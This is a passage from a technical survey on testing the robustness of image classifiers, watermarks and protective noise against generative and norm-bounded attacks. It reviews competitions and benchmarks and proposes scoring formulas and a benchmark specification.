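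Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, describe the scoring. Each track had 300 pictures, and teams could check their score five times a day. The detection score D was the share of pictures that the detector still recognised, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The quality score Q combined eight measures, with lower values meaning less damage. The totals on the final leaderboards match

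$$\sqrt{D^2 + Q^2}$$

so a team that had already removed most marks gained little by removing the rest. The black-box winners had D = 0.043 and Q = 0.136, for a total of 0.143. Removing every remaining mark at the same quality would have improved the total only to 0.136. In the beige-box track, an earlier version of the winning entry had a lower detection score than the final one (0.023 against 0.037), but the team accepted more surviving marks to improve Q from 0.192 to 0.153. The published removal rates are therefore probably lower than the best these attackers could have achieved.

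Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that the watermark-removal competition received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of pictures.

StegaStamp did much worse on the beige-box pictures than in WAVES, where its detection rate was 94.3% after one regeneration. Half of the beige-box pictures carried a modified version of StegaStamp and half carried a variant of Tree-Ring. The winners left about 11 of the 300 marks detectable. Even if all 11 were StegaStamp marks, its detection rate would be about 7%. The winners had adapted an autoencoder to this watermark. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), which describes another entry, reports removing all 150 StegaStamp marks with a quality score of 0.130.

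Shamshad and colleagues removed the Tree-Ring watermark without a generative model, by shifting the image slightly sideways. The cropping results in WAVES had already suggested this weakness.

The competition is better evidence about watermarks than about which team had the best attack. Shamshad and colleagues say they beat the beige-box runner-up by 26% on detection, but the difference was four pictures, 11 against 15. Most of the difference in the totals came from quality, which automatic measures can misjudge. According to Erasing the Invisible (2024), the organisers had human judges choose the winners to prevent teams from exploiting these measures.

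### Later results on watermarks

Abud and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 32 watermarks, 34 attacks and a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Regeneration did the most damage overall, especially with FLUX, a newer family of image generators. Watermarks added to finished pictures were the most vulnerable. Some watermarks built in during generation, such as Gaussian Shading, survived much better. Rotating the picture by anything other than a right angle also defeated many watermarks that had survived other attacks, and no watermark resisted every attack.

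The advantage of built-in watermarks may not last against attacks designed to remove them. MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* describes RAVEN, an attack that redraws a picture with slightly different geometry while keeping its colours and textures. RAVEN lowered detection nearly to chance across 15 watermarks, including Gaussian Shading. As with StegaStamp, a good score against general-purpose regeneration is only an upper bound on a watermark's robustness.

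### Protective noise

Protective noise is an adversarial perturbation that targets an image generator. The defender computes it against one model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on whatever model the attacker uses. If it doesn't, the picture is unprotected, whereas the same failure in noise designed to fool a classifier would mean a failed attack.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks, in which a model replaces part of a photograph according to a text prompt. All six used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate, and their noise could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The attacker cleaned the picture with one of several purifiers and then edited it. Two of the purifiers were the researchers' own, including EditorClean, which redraws the picture with a FLUX model.

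The attack succeeds here when the edit looks like the one the attacker would have got from the unprotected photograph. The table shows the PSNR, in decibels, between the two edits, both made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Higher values mean that less of the protection's effect remains.

| Protection | No purifier | JPEG | GridPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
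| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| MIST | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| None (control) | | 22.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 |

The last row is a control for which the researchers purified and edited unprotected photographs. It shows the best score each purifier could reach. EditorClean came within 0.3 dB of its best score for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, so it removed almost all of their protection. It stayed about 2 dB short for MIST and PhotoGuard, so the paper's title is too strong for those two at this noise level. When the researchers halved the noise limit to 8/255, EditorClean reached about 19.4 dB for both.

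The control also changes the interpretation of the poor edits from GridPure, an older diffusion purifier. GridPure seems to remove nearly all the protection but damage the picture itself, since its scores for all six protections are within about half a decibel of its limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that it sometimes leaves part of the protection in place.

JPEG compression was again a poor predictor of how the generative attack would perform. On AdvDM, JPEG improved the score by only 0.6 dB, which would have suggested that the protection holds, but EditorClean improved it by 2.8 dB. JPEG was sometimes the stronger attack, however. At 8/255, it brought DiffusionGuard to 20.3 dB, compared with 19.4 dB for EditorClean.

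Attackers may not need a purifier either. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures directly to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that the edits were about as good as edits of clean pictures. They support this with sample pictures instead of measurements. They also say they did not try to build the strongest possible attack, so the protections could be weaker than the table suggests.

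### VOID and its adaptive test

*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protection meant to survive regeneration. Earlier protections add noise to steer the generator towards a false picture, but Qiu and colleagues found that the generator tends to remove this noise along with any other. VOID instead increases the randomness in the generator's encoding of the picture and weakens the prompt's influence, so that the output degrades into noise.

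One evaluation compared VOID with 24 other protections, with the noise limited to 8/255. It measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where a higher score is better here because the defender wants the imitations to look nothing like normal output. VOID averaged 365, and the best of the others averaged 113.

In the designers' adaptive test, the attacker knew how VOID works and retrained the whole editing model, including the encoder, to reproduce protected pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID was 247, or 219 when the attacker also counteracted the extra randomness. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this second version of the attack lowered FID to 176. The edited pictures were still badly blurred, and the attack took about two hours on a processor with 80 GB of memory.

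This test was probably too weak. DiffShortcut, an existing general countermeasure to protective noise, lowered FID to between 113 and 131 for three kinds of editing on the same pictures, and an attack designed for a particular defence should do at least as well. The other countermeasures included IMPRESS, which was the weakest purifier in Zhao and colleagues' study and often made edits worse, so withstanding it is little evidence of robustness. They did not include a FLUX-based purifier like EditorClean.

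VOID was also considerably weaker against other editors. On two FLUX models, its FID was 105 and 87, compared with about 300 for similar editing with Stable Diffusion 1.5. VOID still had a large effect, since random noise scored only 8 and 11. Qiu and colleagues consider the resulting images unusable because their colours and content are distorted, but they ran no human study to confirm this. VOID looks stronger than earlier protections, but its robustness to a capable adaptive attacker has not been shown.

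### What carries over to classifier tests

When testing a classifier, evaluators can ask people whether a redrawn dog is still a dog. A watermarked picture has no class label to preserve, so evaluators have to set a limit on quality loss to decide which attacks count. The right limit depends on what the attacker wants. Someone passing off a generated picture as a news photograph needs only a believable scene, while someone selling copies of an artwork needs the details. Evaluators should therefore report detection at several levels of quality, as *WAVES* does, and have people rate a sample of the pictures. Measures that compare pixels are especially unreliable for rotation and cropping, as Abud and colleagues point out, because they score a shifted picture as badly damaged.

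Evidence that a purifier removes adversarial noise doesn't show that it removes watermarks, or the reverse. DiffPure, the best-known purifier for classifiers, was relatively poor at removing watermarks in Abud and colleagues' tests. A watermark can be a strong, structured pattern that the denoiser keeps as part of the picture.

The use of controls and the need for attacks adapted to the defence both carry over. Noise that makes an image generator fail should also disrupt a classifier that uses a generator to purify its inputs. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two recent diffusion purifiers, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the defended classifier kept about 74% accuracy with one purifier and 75% with the other. Under VOID's noise, without the step that hides it from people, accuracy fell to 0.1% with both. Tests of purifiers should therefore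 include an attack on the generator as well as attacks guided by the classifier's loss.

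## Assembling and scoring a benchmark

A benchmark runs one test on many models so people can compare their scores. This is harder with generative attacks than with pixel noise, because each model gets its own attack images and people have to check the labels. No existing benchmark does all of this, but several have solved parts of the problem.

### Benchmarks for norm-bounded attacks

RobustBench ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found at one fixed perturbation limit. Its standard test, AutoAttack, flags a result as possibly unreliable when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues added the flag because of a model whose paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered this to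 7.40%.

The leaderboard excludes randomised classifiers, which keeps out most diffusion purifiers. Croce and colleagues also caution that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in a real deployment.

AttackBench, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe, ranks attacks instead of defences. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks and gives each attack the same number of queries, counting gradient computations as queries. For each attack, it plots the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area under this curve. Scionis and colleagues write the resulting score as

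$$\text{optimality} = \frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{attack}}}{C\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where C is accuracy on unaltered images and A is the area under a curve. The "best" curve takes the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image, and ε_min is the limit at which that curve reaches zero. If C is 0.9, ε_min is 10, and the two areas are 4 and 3, the attack scores (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%. The score is relative to the other attacks, so a mediocre attack can reach 100% in a weak field.

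The same attack can perform very differently depending on which software library implements it. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, because the implementations differed in details such as the loss function and the number of restarts. Testers should therefore reproduce a published result with their copy of an attack before trusting it on a new model, especially a generative attack, which has more settings to get wrong.

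For a generative attack, which has no norm to put on the horizontal axis, a tester can plot accuracy against the number of queries. The number of queries affects results even for attacks that use pixel noise. Scionis and colleagues compared their own combination of attacks with AutoAttack on 13 defences under the l1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of the defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

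MultiRobustBench tests each model against many attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran nine types of attack on CIFAR-10 models, including warping, recolouring and LPIPS-limited changes, each at 20 strengths. They divide a model's accuracy under each attack P by that of a small network trained against P, and then take either the average or the minimum:

$$\text{average} = 100 \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{P} \frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)} \qquad \text{worst} = 100 \cdot \min_{P} \frac{\text{acc}(f,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

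Among 16 models, the best average was 67.76 and the best minimum, from a different model, was 3.30. Every model therefore had at most 3.3% accuracy against at least one attack, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Extra training data raised the average but hardly changed the minimum, so the choice of score affects which training methods seem to work.

### A contest without a norm limit

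The only large competition to score unrestricted attacks on ImageNet took place in 2021. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, report that around a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. Competitors could change a photograph in any way, as long as people still saw the same content. In the first two stages, a program computed the score

$$100 \times s \times \sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\text{FID},200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1-2(d-0.2)}$$

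where s is the attack success rate and d is the LPIPS distance from the original, with values outside the range 0.2 to 0.7 moved to its nearest end.

In the final stage, the organisers ran each finalist's program on 5,000 private photographs. Five people compared each successful attack image with its original. Their majority vote decided whether the content was unchanged (v = 1) or not (v = 0), and they also rated the image's quality, q, out of 5. The total was

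$$\sum_{\text{successful images}} v \cdot \frac{q}{5}$$

The maximum was therefore 5,000. The winners scored 2,210 and the runners-up 2,114.

None of the top five teams used a generative model, and three added ordinary l-infinity noise. The winners tried limits from 4/255 to 64/255 and stopped at the smallest that fooled a separate set of networks. The fourth-placed team tried many methods and chose l-infinity noise because it got a higher machine score.

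The scoring formula partly explains this, because an LPIPS distance of 0.7 or more reduces the whole score to zero. A dog redrawn in a new pose could keep its label perfectly and still score zero. The organisers had included LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online. Small noise also works well against the target networks, which were ordinary ones with some blurring and padding. The result is therefore weak evidence about how generative attacks compare with noise on robust models, but it does show that a scoring formula can lead competitors back to pixel noise even when the rules allow anything.

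### Fixed sets of generated images

Generating a set of difficult images once and running every model on it takes much less computation than generating new images for each model. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to draw objects from 113 classes with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, correctly labelled about 94% of the full pool, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then kept only images that four chosen models all got wrong, and had people check the labels. A ResNet-101 correctly labelled 12.64% of the 4,835 images that remained.

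The low score comes largely from this selection, so it doesn't mean a ResNet-101 fails on most generated pictures. The version of CLIP that scored 94% was one of the four selecting models, so its score on the final set is zero by construction. Models similar to the four may also do worse than models that make different mistakes.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) also uses diffusion models, but increases the strength of each change gradually. This can reveal a classifier that starts with lower accuracy but loses it more slowly as the changes get stronger. The benchmark tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers.

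Both sets measure *distribution shift*, which is how well a model copes with images unlike those it was trained on. They don't measure resistance to an attacker, because nobody searches for the mistakes of the particular model under test. If x′ᵢ is the fixed image for example i and S(xᵢ) is everything the attacker could submit in its place, the two quantities are

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=y_i] \qquad R_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

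Suppose a generator can draw 20 versions of each picture, and a model has an independent 5% chance of getting each version wrong. On a fixed set with one version of each picture, the model's accuracy is 95%. If an attacker can try all 20 versions, accuracy falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, because the model must get every version right.

Running a fixed attack program against each model is better than using fixed images, but a defender can still exploit the program's weaknesses. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless defence that adds a little random noise to the input and reports only 0 or 1 for each class instead of a probability. It completely stopped two standard attacks. One follows the boundary between two classes, which the noise keeps moving, and the other estimates gradients from small changes in the probabilities, which the defence hides.

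### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

Brown and colleagues wanted a test that a defender couldn't pass in this way, so in 2018 they proposed an open-ended contest in which attackers could submit any image. Classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on normal photographs, but a simple hand-written program can't.

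A defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". A single confident mistake would defeat it, but it could abstain on any attack image. To prevent models from abstaining on everything, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a private set of clean photographs correctly. A new defence also had to withstand every attack image submitted so far and process at least one image per minute.

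Attackers would get the code and the weights. At least three people would judge each submitted image, and all of them would have to be certain that it showed one class and not the other. The object would have to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. Drawings and toys wouldn't count, but photorealistic renderings would, so a sufficiently realistic generated image would be allowed.

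The organisers planned to divide the prize money equally between attackers and defenders:

1. A review board would choose promising defences and put a small prize on each, or a team could pay for the prize on its own defence.
2. Each team could submit up to ten attack images a day, and the organisers would publish all of them at the end of the week.
3. Defenders could appeal if they thought an accepted image was ambiguous.
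4. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the total prize pool, once the board had re-examined every image that the judges had rejected.

The limit of ten images a day reduced the judges' work but gave the defence little protection. Attackers had the weights, so they could search for as long as they liked and submit only images that already fooled the model. The appeals were necessary because an attacker could keep submitting similar images. Suppose three judges decide independently, and each is certain about a borderline image half the time. All three will be certain about a given image 12.5% of the time, but at least one of ten such images will pass 74% of the time.

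The contest began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks, and Google Research promised an up-to-date leaderboard in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. In Brown and colleagues' published results, an ordinary ResNet allowed to abstain on 20% of images scored 1.6% under one of the two pixel attacks and 4.0% under the other. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all the attacks with the same abstention allowance.

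The main contest seems never to have started. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying the winning entry and preparing to launch. As of December 2025, the code in Brown and colleagues' repository had not changed since September 2020. Nobody therefore knows whether the model that passed the warm-up would have lasted 90 days in the main contest.

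A benchmark that revives the abstention rule should also require models to answer correctly on most *unattacked* pictures from the generator used for the attacks. The 80% requirement applied only to photographs, so a defence could have passed by abstaining on every picture that looked generated.

### The missing benchmark

| Benchmark | What it admits | Does the attack adapt to the model? | Who checks labels | Score |
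|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Pixel changes within one norm limit | Fixed programs run on each model, and outsiders can add adaptive attacks | Nobody, because the limit is small | Lowest known robust accuracy |
| AttackBench | Pixel changes of increasing size | Fixed programs run on each model | Nobody | Ranks attacks by area under a curve |
| MultiRobustBench | Nine types of change at 20 strengths | Fixed programs run on each model | Nobody | Average and minimum relative accuracy |
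| 2021 competition | Any change that preserves content | Teams tuned attacks using scores from hidden models | Five people per image | Ranks attacks by validity and quality |
| ImageNet-D | 4,835 generated images | No | People, once | Accuracy |
| 2018 contest (main phase never held) | Any clear bird or bicycle | Yes, with full access | At least three people, unanimously | Survival for 90 days |

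Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded in their 2026 survey that nobody had built a benchmark specifically for adversarial inputs made with diffusion models. Their literature search ended in May 2026 and focused mainly on language models, so they could have missed a benchmark for image models.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no benchmark that runs diffusion attacks against each submitted defence and has people check the results. Researchers still assemble their own comparisons, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues did in November. Two existing projects cover part of this need. ImageNet-D consists of diffusion images selected because models fail on them. SCOOTER, which Fazlija and colleagues call a benchmark, covers three diffusion attacks, but it measures how altered the images look and doesn't rank defences. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an earlier description of SCOOTER, also planned an online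 leaderboard of attacks and a database of their images.

### Scoring formulas and a worked case

For each test image i, let cᵢ be 1 if the model labels the unaltered image correctly and 0 otherwise. Let b_{a,i} be 1 if attack a *breaks* the image, which means that it produces an admissible image that the model gets wrong and that judges give the intended label. For n images and a pool of attacks 𝒜, the main scores are

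$$\text{robust accuracy: } R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,(1-b_{a,i})$$

$$\text{worst case: } R_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i \prod_{a \in \mathcal{A}} (1-b_{a,i})$$

$$\text{attack success rate: } \frac{\sum_i c_i\, b_{a,i}}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The product is 1 only for images that survive every attack.

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. A norm-bounded attack makes it misclassify 350 of the 900. A generative attack makes it misclassify 500, and judges confirm the label for 400 of those. The norm-bounded attack also succeeds on 150 of those 400, so at least one of the two attacks succeeds on 350 + 400 − 150 = 600 images.

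| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 900/1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, norm-bounded attack | (900 − 350)/1,000 | 55% |
| Robust accuracy, generative attack | (900 − 400)/1,000 | 50% |
| The same, counting unconfirmed images as breaks | (900 − 500)/1,000 | 40% |
| Robust accuracy, both attacks | (900 − 600)/1,000 | 30% |
| Success rate, norm-bounded attack | 350/900 | 38.9% |
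| Success rate, generative attack | 400/900 | 44.4% |
| Label validity among images that fooled the model | 400/500 | 80% |

Success rates are easy to misread because their denominators differ. Cinà and colleagues' formula divides by all the test images and counts as successes those the model got wrong before the attack. For the norm-bounded attack, it would give (100 + 350)/1,000, or 45%, instead of 350/900, or 38.9%. Robust accuracy is the safer headline figure because its denominator is always the full test set.

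The main score should be the 50%, which counts the 100 unconfirmed images as survivals, because counting them as breaks would penalise the model for answers that may be right. However, counting them as survivals assumes that the attacker couldn't have found a valid image with another try. The 40%, which counts them as breaks, should be reported beside the main score to show how much the result depends on the labels.

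Judges should check the norm-bounded images too, because checking only the generative images makes the generative attack look weaker by comparison. If judges rejected 28% of the norm-bounded images, the share that Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid on CIFAR-10, the norm-bounded attack would have about 253 confirmed breaks, and robust accuracy would be 65% instead of 55%.

### Sampling error

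A different random sample of test images would have given slightly different scores. The 95% margin of error for a robust accuracy R is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

| Robust accuracy | Margin with 1,000 images | Margin with 256 images |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | ±3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| 30% | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |

Many tests of purifiers use 256 or 512 images because the attacks are slow. A leaderboard based on 256 images can't reliably rank models that are a few points apart.

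Comparisons on the same images should use the images on which the results differ. In the worked case, 250 images fell only to the generative attack and 200 only to the norm-bounded one. If these numbers are p and q, the margin for the 5-point difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(p+q)-\frac{(p-q)^2}{n}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

so the generative attack is probably the stronger one. With 256 images and the same proportions, the margin would be 8.2 points and the test would be inconclusive.

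These formulas assume independent images. A thousand attack images made from 100 photographs give much less information than a thousand made from 1,000 different photographs. The margins also leave out the largest source of error, a weak attack. The first published score for DiffPure had a margin of about 4 points, but better gradients later lowered the score by 24 points.

### Separate scores or the worst case

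**The worst-case score should be the main result when one attacker could use any of the attacks.** Someone trying to get past a filter will use whatever works on a given picture, so the relevant figure is 30%. The two separate scores aren't enough to calculate this. With 350 and 400 breaks among 900 images, the combined score could be anywhere from 15%, if the attacks broke entirely different images, to 50%, if the generative attack broke every image the other one did. The benchmark therefore has to record the result of each attack on each image.

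If a model's accuracy is 55% under one attack and 50% under another, the minimum over attacks is 50%. This is its accuracy against an attacker who must choose one method and use it on every image. MultiRobustBench's "worst" score is this minimum, while AutoAttack combines results image by image, which gives a different quantity.

**Separate scores for each type of attack are better than a single worst-case score for finding out what a defence does.** Two models can both score 30%, one because it fails on noise and the other because it fails on redrawn images, and they need different work. A certificate or a claim limited to small changes also needs its own norm-bounded score. Adding attacks can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so worst-case scores from different years are comparable only if they used the same pool of attacks.

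Averaging scores across attacks makes sense if the tester knows how often each attack will occur, but real attackers choose their methods and tend to move towards the ones that work.

A leaderboard can rank models by their worst-case score and publish the separate scores, accuracy on unaltered images, and label validity alongside. If models can abstain, it also needs to show how often they do.

### A specification

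The values below suit an ImageNet classifier whose developers call it robust without stating a limit. Other claims need different values, but every item still needs one before testing starts.

1. **Claim.** Write down the exact claim and the attacker it covers. Here, the model should label a photograph correctly even if someone with its weights adds noise to it or redraws it.
2. **Admissible set.** Use 1,000 source photographs that developers haven't seen. Allow noise up to 4/255 and any redrawing by a named generator in which people still see the original class. Prohibit added objects from other ImageNet classes. Fix the number of queries and random starts.
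3. **Attacks.** Run AutoAttack, DiffAttack with the tested model's own gradients, and the 360-query diffusion attack. First check each program against a published result. Save every image to a file and score the reloaded file.
4. **Control.** Run each generator with the attack switched off, and publish accuracy on those pictures as a separate score.
5. **Adaptive round.** Publish the model and invite outsiders to attack it for 90 days. Ask them for programs instead of single images, as in the final stage of the 2021 competition, and run these on private photographs. This measures how often an attack works, whereas the 2018 rules would have shown only whether one ever did.
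6. **Label check.** Have people check every image that fools the model, including the norm-bounded ones. Accept a label on three votes out of three, or four out of five after a 2–1 split. A random sample isn't enough here, because the worst-case score requires knowing which images are valid.
7. **Held-out generators.** Keep at least one generator with a different decoder secret until the developers have fixed the defence. Run both a familiar attack method and a caption search on it, and report these scores separately.
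8. **Cost.** Publish queries, computing time and judging costs. At the speeds reported earlier, DiffAttack, the query attack and a caption search take about 36 hours of processor time per model for 1,000 images. Judging up to 900 successful images from each of these three and AutoAttack would cost about $300, or perhaps twice that with a long list of labels. Unlike ImageNet-D, the benchmark has to pay this again for every new model.
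9. **Renewal.** Give each pool of attacks a version number, and review it at least once a year and whenever a clearly stronger attack appears. Chen, Cheng and colleagues published theirs only six months after Alotaibi and Ahmed's search ended. Saved results for each image mean that testers only need to run the new attack on the old models. Once a held-out generator becomes public, move it to the tuning set and choose a new one. Keep confirmed attack images as an entry test for new defences, as the 2018 contest planned, but don't count success on them as evidence of robustness, because developers can train on them.
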